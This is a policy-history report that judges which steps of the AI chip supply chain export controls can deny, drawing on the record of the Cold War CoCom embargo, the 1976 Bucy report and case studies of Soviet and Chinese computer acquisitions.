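# Which AI supply chain chokepoints deny capability, judged by the record of the Cold War technology embargo

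## What CoCom was and how an AI chip is made

An export control is a law that bars companies from selling certain goods or know-how to certain foreign buyers, or requires them to get a government licence first. Western governments have twice used such controls on a large scale to hold back a rival's technology. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo against the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Since 2019, and much more broadly since October 2022, the United States and a few allies have restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, especially those that train and run artificial intelligence, and to the machines used to make advanced chips.

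Both efforts rely on chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that a buyer cannot do without and few suppliers can provide. A Pentagon task force argued in 1976 that controls work best on steps that are new, mastered by few suppliers and dependent on the supplier's continuing help to the buyer. The long Cold War record can be used to test that idea, and the AI chip supply chain is the obvious place to apply it now.

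### The Cold War committee

CoCom grew out of private talks among the United States, Britain and France. The fullest contemporary account of its workings is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The founders settled the framework in November 1949, and work began on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain (1985) and Australia (1989) brought membership to a peak of seventeen, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Sweden and Switzerland, which also made some of the listed goods, stayed outside but cooperated quietly and a little unpredictably.

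CoCom had no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that its members had ever put their understanding in writing. The secrecy was useful because several European governments would have had trouble defending the embargo at home. West German officials told the office that a formal CoCom, ratified by parliaments, would probably collapse. At first, American money held the members together. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under the Battle Act, the US threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped forbidden goods, but it never did so.

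The members kept three lists. One covered arms, one covered nuclear materials and reactors, and the third, the industrial list, covered "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list, which had three parts of its own:

- International List I held embargoed items, which members agreed not to sell to the communist countries without the committee's permission.
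- International List II held items that members could sell up to a fixed value or number of units.
- International List III held items that members could sell freely, provided they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

CoCom never published these lists. The researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated from national regulations and interviews that the embargo list had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 (during the Korean War), 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976. The count is a crude measure because one item could cover a single alloy or a whole class of computers, but the wartime peak and the later cut are too large to be explained by how the items were worded.

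A company that wanted to sell something on List I asked its own government, which took the request to the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so every member had a veto. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, notes that the United States used it most. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, members turned down 31 of 1,087 requests in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet American companies also made about half the requests, largely because they led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

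The small number of refusals understates the embargo's effect, because companies had little reason to apply for exports they expected to be refused, and many requests ended without a refusal. In 1976 applicants withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that the committee approved. The rules called for an answer in 18 days, but the American delegation often missed that deadline, and the need for CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most US export cases. A government that disliked the answer could declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway, though members did so only about a dozen times in thirty years.

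American law also kept US goods under US control after they were sold abroad, so a French company that had bought a licensed American product needed a new American licence to resell it to the East. The allies resented this rule, and today's chip controls include a direct descendant of it.

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, which restricted exports to China and North Korea more tightly than exports to the Soviet bloc. This "China differential" ended in 1957, after which the same controls applied to both China and the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s, American policy favored China over the Soviet Union. By 1983, Marks writes, the Commerce Department had moved China into the same licensing group as Western European NATO members, though it still reviewed or refused the most sensitive exports.

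CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is far looser. It began with 33 countries, including Russia. Lind and Mastanduno now count 42 members and Marks counts 44, and China is not one of them. Members share a control list and tell one another about sales, but they cannot veto each other's exports, and the arrangement names no target country. The list includes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, but the arrangement does not require members to withhold them from China. The United States has therefore built its controls outside Wassenaar, through its own regulations and separate understandings with a few allies.

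### The path of an AI chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries "billions of components that store, move, and process data", according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. An AI chip is a processor built to do a great many simple calculations at once. This section follows the making of one example, Nvidia's H200, which recurs in the recent history of the controls. The classification of steps largely follows *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's policy research staff.

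Making an AI chip starts with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out the chip's components and check that the circuit will work before it is made. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, supply most of this software, and the German group Siemens is the third large vendor.

The next part of the supply chain is the factory's tools and materials. A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Machines deposit a thin film and cover it with a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit, and other machines etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The factory repeats this cycle many times. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the newest kind, and a leading maker of the older deep ultraviolet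 (DUV) kind. Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are among the main suppliers of the other tools. Japanese chemical companies make most of the advanced photoresist. Other countries also depend on China for some materials, and China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets in response to American controls.

Most designers of AI chips own no factory. They send their design files to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, makes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Samsung of South Korea is a smaller rival. China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes processors for the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. This means that an earlier description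 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of the United States and a few democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips is no longer quite accurate, though it doesn't show how good SMIC's chips are or how many it can make.

A fast processor is of little use if it must wait for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron supply it. ChangXin Memory Technologies leads China's attempt to make its own.

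Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks with very dense connections to make the finished chip. TSMC does much of this work, and specialist assembly companies such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do some of it. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, its American rival AMD also sells them, and Huawei sells the Ascend series in China.

Computer makers such as Dell and Supermicro put the finished chips into servers, and data centres link thousands of servers so that they can work on one job. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta run the largest fleets. Many of these companies, and smaller operators in other countries, also rent out computing. A customer sends its work over a network to chips it does not own, so a Chinese company can use an American chip that has never entered China. Most of the trade that CoCom policed had no real equivalent to this remote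 use, and for years the chip controls largely did not cover it either.

### The present controls in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the American rules. They have come in stages, with several reversals.

- In 2019 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology. In May 2020 the bureau extended the ban to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools or software, a longer reach than the old re-export licence.
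- On 7 October 2022, the date given in WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024), the bureau issued the first broad rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole.
- In 2023 it added Macau (January) and tightened the rules (October). The US government also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools. The Dutch block on EUV exports, which CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* discusses, is part of the allied side of the regime.
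- In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, equipment for advanced packaging and more chipmaking tools.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- In spring 2025 the bureau required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and for design software. That summer it approved H20 sales and dropped the software requirement.
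- In September 2025 it extended the controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended that rule in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. A 25% tariff on such chips followed on 14 January 2026 and a case-by-case licensing rule on 15 January, both set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
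- On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping those licensed chips to China.
- On 19 November 2026 a rule on rented computing took effect, four days after the announcement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

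### Later, fewer, worse, dearer

Whether such controls work depends on what one means by denying a capability. Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but they find the answer much less clear if the aim was to keep the West ahead in military technology. Keeping a rival from ever gaining a capability is an extreme and rare case. Short of that, a control can do four things.

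An embargo can delay a rival's access to technology. A French official who dealt with CoCom praised it to the Office of Technology Assessment because it "acts as a brake on technology transfer". The measure here is lead time, the number of years by which one country's practice is ahead of another's.

An export control can leave the rival with fewer units, which was the explicit purpose of the quotas on International List II. It can leave the rival with a worse version, as when Nvidia designed chips for China with slower links between processors after the October 2022 rules. It can also raise the rival's costs for the same product through higher prices, smugglers' margins or wasteful production at home. CSIS reports that the first rounds of chip controls caused price spikes in China for some types of device.

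A buyer can often trade one of these losses for another. Suppose a Chinese company needs the computing power of 10,000 good chips but can buy only chips half as fast. If it can find 20,000 of them, it gets its computing power and pays for the extra hardware, electricity and networking, so the worse chip has become a dearer computer. If it can find only 12,000, it ends up with the equivalent of 6,000 good chips, and the loss is one of quantity. If it waits two years for a domestic factory to make the rest, the loss is one of time. (The arithmetic flatters the slower chips, because some performance goes missing whenever a job is spread over more of them.)

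A smuggled machine in a Soviet laboratory, or a single Chinese processor that matches an American one, proves that the denial was not total, but it doesn't show how many more there were, how reliably they worked or what they cost. Establishing that requires dates of first use, production counts, performance figures and prices, and for the Cold War cases some of those survive only in intelligence estimates. The question for each control, old or new, is which of the four outcomes occurred, and to what extent.

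## The theory that denial works on new, concentrated, service-dependent steps

For two decades American export policy treated almost every manufactured good as a candidate for control, even one with purely civilian uses. The reasoning, according to Van Atta, Gandle and Cauley's *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, a contractor's study for the Pentagon, was that anything shipped to the Soviet Union freed Soviet factories for military work. Congress narrowed the test in 1969. Officials now had to show that an export would raise an adversary's military capability enough to damage American security, but nobody had settled how much was enough. The most influential answer came from a Pentagon task force in 1976.

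### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is best known as the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the executive vice president of the chip company Texas Instruments who chaired the task force. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. Most of their members worked for companies such as General Electric, Boeing and Intel. Those companies sold products that export rules covered, so they had a commercial interest in one of the report's main recommendations, to free most finished products from control.

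The task force argued that a country becomes stronger by learning to design and make things, much more than by buying them. What matters is "the detail of how to do things", which companies acquire slowly and can teach. A government that releases this know-how can never take it back, and the buyer can build on it. Taking a finished product apart, on the other hand, rarely reveals how its maker produced it. The task force therefore wanted officials to judge a product by what it lets its user do, ignore the buyer's promises about its purpose, and save their effort for three kinds of export:

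- detailed design and manufacturing information, especially when the seller also teaches the buyer to use it;
- keystone equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line otherwise made of ordinary equipment;
- products that come with sophisticated instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them.

Keystone equipment is the closest thing in the 1976 text to a modern chokepoint. A buyer learns little about designing the product from such a machine, but a country that already has the rest of the production line may have no other way to raise its output quickly.

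The task force also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over in working order, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchange and training. Consulting and engineering documents were in the middle, and commercial brochures and trade exhibits came last. Methods rank higher the more actively the seller helps. A machine ranks sixth if sold with know-how and eleventh if not, while a licence can rank second, ninth or thirteenth, depending on how much teaching comes with it. The members admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary". It was not based on measurements, but the four subcommittees, which worked on very different industries, ranked the 17 methods in much the same order.

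The rule for deciding what to deny is based on lead time. Revolutionary advances are jumps that come from a new concept, while evolutionary ones are small improvements from daily practice. If both countries are on the same evolutionary track, the lead shrinks whatever governments do, because the leader must work everything out alone while the follower gains from its own work and from what leaks out. How fast knowledge leaks depends largely on how many countries practise the technology. Export controls on such a track can only delay the follower, and officials should approve a sale once the buyer would gain little from it.

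A revolutionary advance is easier to protect because few people have the know-how, they realise that it is valuable, and outsiders may need experience in an unfamiliar field before they can use it. The task force wanted the government to deny the key elements of such an advance outright, and to treat a large enough bundle of evolutionary improvements the same way, since the buyer would receive them all at once.

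### Three conditions, unevenly supported

People now often summarize this tradition as saying that denial works best on steps that are new, held by few suppliers and dependent on the supplier's continuing help. The 1976 text firmly supports the claim about new steps, partly supports the one about few suppliers and hardly supports the one about continuing help.

The immaturity criterion comes directly from the task force's conclusion that export controls are most effective at slowing the flow of rapidly changing technologies.

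The case for concentration rests on the link between leakage and the number of countries, and on one comparison between industries. In three of the four industries, some companies had been selling know-how that their competitors kept secret, in return for cash or exclusive access to a state-run market. The American jet engine makers had not. The task force credited the very small number of suppliers, the long development cycles and the large amount of capital a new engine needed. But it added that "a recent incident" had shown that the international engine industry was as willing to sell as the others. The comparison is weak evidence because it relies on one industry in which only the American companies held back, and the small number of suppliers was only one of three explanations.

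The modern theory treats a buyer's dependence on service as a means of denial, but in 1976 the task force saw servicing mainly as a danger, because teaching a buyer to maintain a jet engine or a computer also teaches some of its design. Servicing could also guard against misuse. Sellers of large computers sometimes had to keep staff on site and report each month how the customer had used the machine. The task force distrusted this arrangement because a seller has little reason to report misuse by a good customer. It came closest to the modern idea when discussing penalties. It noted that the government could respond to a moderate violation by stopping further sales of supporting products, and described this as a mild sanction.

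Officials now see a machine that needs its maker's engineers as a source of continuing power over the buyer. Lind and Mastanduno report that in 2025 the Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining their companies' machines at Chinese plants. Service dependence is a plausible addition to the theory because a supplier can stop servicing a machine after selling it but can't take back know-how it has shared. The addition needs its own evidence, though, and can't rest on the Bucy report.

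Recent controls provide some evidence. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Mark Dallas compares two Chinese companies that lost access to products with similarly dominant American suppliers. Huawei depended on foreign foundries to make its chips and on design software that American companies license for short periods and update remotely. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. The foundry SMIC depended on American machines that were already installed. Its revenue rose from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion in the third quarter of 2022. Dallas attributes much of the difference to how quickly each kind of supplier could withdraw. The comparison isn't clean, since SMIC also received state money and orders from Chinese companies that could no longer buy abroad, but it does show that a supplier's market share alone is a poor guide to whether denial will work.

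The Pentagon adopted Bucy's approach as interim policy in 1977, and Congress ordered a list of militarily critical technologies in 1979. Van Atta and colleagues say the aim was to protect technologies in which the United States led by, for example, five or more years. They also found that the Commerce Department had made no voluntary move to adopt the approach, and that some CoCom governments seemed to have no legal power over exports of technical know-how. CoCom therefore never operated under Bucy's rules. Its history can show whether denial tended to succeed where his conditions were met, but not how well a policy built on them would have worked.

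### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers helps show why the number of suppliers should matter. Suppose each supplier of a banned machine has a 10% chance each year of breaking the embargo, whether by selling the machine, licensing the design or letting a dealer ship it on. The probability that a single supplier complies for five years is 0.9^5, or 59%. If there are eight suppliers and they act independently, the probability that all of them comply for five years is 0.9^40, or 1.5%. For the eight to match the single supplier's 59%, each could have only a 1.3% chance of breaking the embargo in a year.

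Real suppliers are not independent, because their governments consult each other and a thaw in relations tempts them all at the same time. If all eight always made the same decision, they would hold as well as one supplier, at 59%. A committee such as CoCom was a way to move its members from the lower figure for independent suppliers towards 59%.

A second calculation shows how much time an embargo gains if suppliers hold to it. Suppose the buyer needs eight years to develop the machine alone, or three years if a supplier teaches it. (The task force drew both paths on a graph but put no numbers on them.) An embargo that never breaks gains five years. If a supplier defects after two years and starts teaching the buyer, the buyer finishes in year five and the embargo has gained two years. A defection from year five onwards makes no difference, because the buyer will finish alone in year eight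 anyway.

The embargo therefore only has to survive for five years, the period used in the first calculation. Averaged over all the possible dates of a first defection, and counting whole years only, the expected gain is:

- one supplier: 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^5 = 3.7 years;
- eight independent suppliers: the same sum with 0.9^8, or 0.43, in place of 0.9, which comes to 0.7 years.

A delay of 3.7 years matters a great deal if the technology is so immature that each new version of the machine makes the last one obsolete, and much less if the design has hardly changed in a decade.

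### Weaponized interdependence and the "chokepoint fallacy"

The best-known modern theory of chokepoints comes from the study of networks. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global business tends to gather around a few hubs, which become very hard to replace because users join the network that others already use and costs fall with size. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

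The paper's first case is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Together, the United States and its allies had the legal power to make SWIFT hand over information and cut banks off. In the second case, the internet, the United States also had the hubs and used them for surveillance on a huge scale. But it had no domestic institutions that could order internet companies to exclude another country, so it had no chokepoint to use. The paper concludes that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions. For export controls, this means concentration should count only where a government can tell the few suppliers what to do.

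The theory fits chipmaking imperfectly. A new payments network has to persuade thousands of banks to move together, even if its technology is better, while a new maker of etching machines only has to persuade a few factories that its machine works. Hubs that get their strength from their users may therefore last longer than those that rely on a technical lead. Bucy's task force called technological lead time "extremely perishable". Farrell and Newman expect targeted states to try to escape, and note that Washington's move to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of global supply chains seems to have made Beijing reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

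Ansgar Baums goes further in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). He objects that "choke point" has no clear definition, that governments based policy on the idea without testing it, and that few people in the chip industry believe any chokepoint lasts. He also argues that controls hasten their own failure. China set up a national chip fund of about $20 billion in 2014 and added some $32 billion in 2019, but the results were unimpressive because Chinese companies preferred better and cheaper foreign products. The controls took that choice away, so the companies had to buy from Chinese suppliers.

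The complaint about definitions is fair, but an indispensable step with few suppliers is a clear enough idea. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would apply something similar by requiring officials to identify "key chokepoint" chipmaking equipment every year. A separate proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives points to a usable test, which is whether any country of concern makes such equipment in high volume and with comparable capabilities. Dallas's warning about "mirage" chokepoints also applies, since a product with a 90% market share is not a chokepoint if buyers can redesign their own products to avoid it.

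The theory's supporters mostly agree that no chokepoint lasts. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang 2021), a review of decades of research, concludes that export controls delay a determined rival but cannot stop it for good, and that officials should drop a control once the technology has spread. For computers, one study cited by GAO in 1998 put that point at 7,000 million theoretical operations per second, finding that controlling the spread of machines rated below that level would cost too much to be practical. A control that eventually fails may still have been worthwhile, depending on how many years it gained and what it cost.

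Baums's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. In the example above, if the embargo spurs the buyer to finish in five years instead of eight, the most time the embargo can gain falls from five years to two. The incentive may undercut an embargo more when the banned item is a finished product. A buyer that can't import good chips goes without them for a time, but may build an industry that it might never have built with imports available. Any assessment of a control has to count both the temporary shortage and the incentive to build.

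### Absorption and volume

Two other factors might explain the Cold War outcomes as well as the three conditions do, or better. One is absorption, the buyer's ability to use, copy and spread a technology once it has it. The task force wrote that a transfer succeeds when the receiver has a clear, funded goal, competent people, and an industry that can provide parts, supplies and instruments, but it assumed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these. Lind and Mastanduno instead believe that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not absorb the technology it obtained.

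If they are right, we can infer little about the embargo's effect from the size of the Soviet lag. For the same invented machine, a very badly organised buyer might need eight years alone and seven with a teacher, so the embargo accounts for at most one year of its long lag. A very capable buyer might need three years alone and two with a teacher, so the embargo again gains at most one year. Denying know-how gains the most time against a buyer between these two, who can learn from others but would struggle alone.

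A country's ability to absorb technology also changes over time, and trade can raise it. The Defense Science Board task force worried that Soviet programmers and managers would gain skills by using ordinary commercial computers, and no safeguard against military use could prevent that.

Volume is how many units the buyer needs before a technology becomes useful. A navy may need only a few special milling machines to make quieter propellers, as the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the 1980s showed, so one dishonest sale can undo a control. Large-scale AI computing needs far more units. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, Chinese technology companies had more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips on order, worth over $16 billion. Smugglers might supply tens of thousands of chips and still leave most of that demand unmet.

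High volume can protect a control even where supply is only moderately concentrated. If eight suppliers make a machine and the buyer needs just one, the control fails as soon as any of them sells. But a buyer that needs a million units will still fall short if only one small supplier defects. Someone who looked only at suppliers would attribute the control's success to concentration.

### The scorecard

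Each case below ends with a scorecard. The first part of the scorecard rates the three conditions and the two rival factors as they stood when the control began.

| Factor | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | Leading practice still changes every few years, and outsiders cannot easily learn it | The method is spreading, but the newest version is still hard to copy | The method is long established and widely taught |
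| Concentration | One to three firms, all under governments that enforce the control | Four to eight firms, or a government that wavers | More firms, or a capable maker outside the control |
| Service dependence | The product fails or degrades within months without its supplier | It runs for years, with growing trouble or costly substitutes | Ordinary maintenance keeps it running |
| Absorption | The buyer can use, copy and spread it within a few years | The buyer can use it but copies it slowly or in small numbers | The buyer struggles to use it outside a few favoured sites |
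| Volume | Tens of thousands of units or more | Hundreds or thousands | Fewer than a hundred |

High ratings on the three conditions and on volume should favour denial. High absorption should usually work against it, although, as the example showed, an embargo can achieve little when absorption is very low. Borderline ratings are a matter of judgement and could go either way.

The second part records whether the control left the buyer with later, fewer, worse or more expensive goods, and how long the effect lasted. It also rates our confidence in that finding. Confidence is high when production records or dates of first use from the buyer's side agree with what Western governments believed, medium when several independent estimates agree, and low when the case rests on one estimate or an interested party's claim. Since a long lag may have other causes, the duration score should cover only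 the part of the lag that evidence ties to the control.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, compares American chip controls with China's rare earth controls on durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability, and judges the American chokepoint stronger. But durability is a result that a theory of denial has to explain, so this report's scorecard keeps causes separate from results.

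The theory predicts that denial will be longest and deepest for steps that rate high on all three conditions: newness, concentration and service dependence. It would be weakened if steps with low ratings stayed out of reach for just as long. It would also be weakened if outcomes depended on the buyer's ability to absorb technology, so that a weak buyer lagged even in technologies it had obtained freely while a strong buyer soon mastered steps held by a single supplier. Another challenge would be if outcomes depended on volume, with small orders always leaking and large ones never doing so, however many suppliers there were. The evidence could also undermine just one condition. For example, if denial worked equally well for concentrated steps with and without service dependence, that would suggest that reliance on the supplier's engineers does not strengthen denial.

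The Cold War is an awkward test of these patterns because the main buyer, the Soviet Union, was the same throughout and may have been bad at absorbing almost any technology. Comparing different steps for the same buyer in the same years partly solves this, since the country's general weaknesses apply to all of them. Hindsight can also bias the test, because knowing that the Soviet Union failed to master a technology makes it easy to call that technology immature. The most informative cases are those that don't fit the patterns, such as a product with many suppliers that the buyer still went without for ten years, or a machine from a single maker that it copied in three.

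## Computers: what the embargo kept from the Soviet bloc and China

CoCom's members began restricting computer sales to communist countries in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong 2025). Over the next three decades the rules covered three kinds of machine. Mainframes were the large central computers that ministries and companies used to keep their records. Supercomputers were the fastest machines, built in small numbers for scientific calculation. Minicomputers, and later personal computers, were cheap enough to put in a single laboratory or on a desk. The Soviet bloc wanted all three in overlapping years, so its general weaknesses can't explain why it did better with some than with others.

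### Mainframes and the decision to copy IBM

In the late 1950s Soviet computer designers were serious rivals to Western ones, as Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on Soviet technology policy. Production was much weaker. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the Soviet Union built about 800 computers in 1970, against some 16,000 in the United States. From 1955 to 1969 the Soviet Union built 5,200 and the United States 90,000. The Soviet government wanted 32,000 computers installed by the mid-1970s, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British export control records. At the 1970 rate, building that many would have taken forty years.

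In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to close the gap with Western computers. A joint resolution of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers made imported computers part of the plan for mass production, and resources moved away from Soviet designs. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick calls this the "Make-or-Take" decision. It led to a copying programme called Ryad ("series"), a family of mainframes that the Soviet Union and its East European allies developed together. The first generation was based on IBM's System/360 and the second on System/370. This was a low-risk choice, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), because IBM had already proved the design and the bloc could use IBM's software instead of writing most of its own.

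The Soviet bloc copied IBM's computers, but ICL, the company that Britain had formed in 1968 by merging nearly all its computer makers, had also wanted to provide the model. Its chairman, John Wall, visited Moscow in the winter of 1969 and told the British technology minister that he believed he could persuade the Russians to base their new machines on ICL's System 4. He put the possible orders from Eastern Europe at £50 million to £100 million over five years. He also asked the government not to tell IBM, because he expected it to "pull every string in Washington" to delay the licences.

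The Soviet Union bought some Western computers and stole others. In 1963 the KGB expanded its small section for scientific and technical espionage into a full directorate, and the commission that coordinated supplies for the Soviet armed forces gave the directorate lists of what to acquire. In 1975 the directorate had 22 officers in Paris, nine in London and six in Helsinki, according to *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019).

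Soviet buyers were badly organised. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, which draws on Soviet archives, reports that ministries, enterprises and intelligence departments often bid against one another for the same Western product. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue one IBM computer. Ministries also asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. This duplication worsened the shortage of Western computers that the embargo had caused.

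The first models in both generations of Soviet Ryad computers went into use about seven or eight years after their IBM counterparts. CIA analysts added roughly four years to that lag for the typical user, because the Soviet machines were fewer, lower in quality and worse value for money. Copying sets a minimum lag, because the copyist can start only when the original is on sale and then has to produce a working version in its own factories. One large model, the ES-1060, was delayed from the first generation to the second partly because its fast circuits overheated.

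Cappiello thinks the 1967 decision did lasting damage. Soviet institutes abandoned much of their original work to reverse-engineer Western models, and Soviet progress came to depend on Western companies. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, said later that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". The decision came within months of an American move to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe, and Cappiello believes the two were connected, though her evidence is largely the timing. If she is right, loosening a control helped weaken the Soviet computer industry, which is the reverse of Ansgar Baums's argument that controls push a buyer to build its own industry.

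The United States helped to create another supplier to the Soviet bloc by refusing computers to an ally. It would not supply IBM computers for the French hydrogen bomb programme, and the refusal helped to prompt a national computer plan, Plan Calcul, and a national computer company, CII. CII then looked for customers in Eastern Europe, and France went ahead in Romania without CoCom's approval.

It isn't clear that Soviet designers would have done better alone. The United States was already building twenty times as many computers as the Soviet Union in 1970, before Ryad could have had much effect, and the big machines that Soviet institutes designed outside the Ryad programme had serious problems too. The reasons the CIA listed for the Soviet lag in 1985 were almost all domestic. They included rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality,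 managers with no reason to take risks, and designs that factories could not make. The embargo stopped the bloc from buying the latest IBM mainframes in quantity, so it explains some of the lag of seven or eight years, but probably not most of it.

### Scientific computers and the safeguards attached to them

American officials worried most about the fastest computers. In 1968 they argued in CoCom that computers could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. In 1970 the United States vetoed the British company ICL's sale of two computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, citing their American components. Prime Minister Edward Heath wrote to President Nixon about the sale. Two months later Nixon allowed it on condition that Britain support "tight controls" on computers at the next review of CoCom's lists.

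The usual compromise was to sell the computer with safeguards, which were conditions on its use and ways to check that the buyer met them. The historian Mario Daniels, whom Gong quotes, calls the arrangement for Soviet purchases a "special, unusually elaborate international regime". The safeguards included the resident staff and monthly reports that the Bucy task force distrusted. Sellers disliked the system too. The chief executive of the American company Control Data complained to the Pentagon that its "inconsistent" reviews of computer exports to Eastern Europe were making its relations with industry "adversarial" (Phenomenal World, 2021).

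China's refusal to allow on-site inspection hindered its purchases of American computers. In February 1975 the American company Burroughs planned to sell China a B-7700, a powerful machine with uses from hydraulic engineering to metallurgy. American officials wanted strict on-site checks, which China would not accept, and in September a US government review board rejected the sale. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, told Deng Xiaoping that American policy barred the sale of computers capable of ten million operations a second to both China and the Soviet Union.

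The other machine, Control Data's Cyber 172, was about as sophisticated. Its buyer wanted it for one purpose, processing seismic data in the search for offshore oil, and that made it easier to approve. The bargaining was still slow:

- In 1974 Control Data's French and Canadian subsidiaries competed for the order, and the French one won a contract worth $6.7 million.
- In May 1975 it applied for an American licence, and in September the French government pressed Washington to hurry.
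- In March 1976 the US Commerce Department set its conditions, which included limits on official use at the seismic data centre for at least three years.
- Two months later Control Data offered instead to station a technician on site for eighteen months, with possible visits afterwards. The Chinese agreed in principle, but would not give the technician unrestricted access.
- The United States approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979.

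Delivery came about five years after the contract, although Gong attributes the last three years to administrative procedure. The supplier's technician was there partly to watch what the customer did, and China saw his presence as a drawback of the deal. Modern officials considering service dependence, by contrast, think of the supplier's engineer as someone they can withdraw to make a machine fail.

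True supercomputers were harder for the Soviet Union to match. The American company Cray Research delivered the first commercial one, the Cray-1, in 1976. In early 1985 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had nothing in the same class. The best Soviet hope was the Elbrus project in Moscow. The Elbrus-1 could in principle combine up to ten processors, but all but one of the machines known to a CIA source had a single processor. The CIA's analysts suspected that the designers lacked an operating system that could manage more than two.

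By a rough calculation, one imported supercomputer capable of 100 million operations a second would have matched or beaten all the single-processor Elbrus-1 computers the Soviet Union had made by the end of 1984. The CIA thought that Soviet factories had made five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, or 30 to 60 in total. According to a Soviet brochure, which the CIA considered optimistic, a one-processor machine could perform 1.5 million operations a second, so sixty of them would have managed 90 million. The next model, the Elbrus-2, was designed to exceed 100 million, and the CIA expected it to be the first Soviet supercomputer. A single imported machine of that class could also have worked on problems too large to split among the Elbrus-1s. Counting operations is a crude way to compare computers, and the sum leaves out other Soviet machines such as the M-10, which ran at about 5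 million operations a second, but the gap is large enough that considerable error would not close it.

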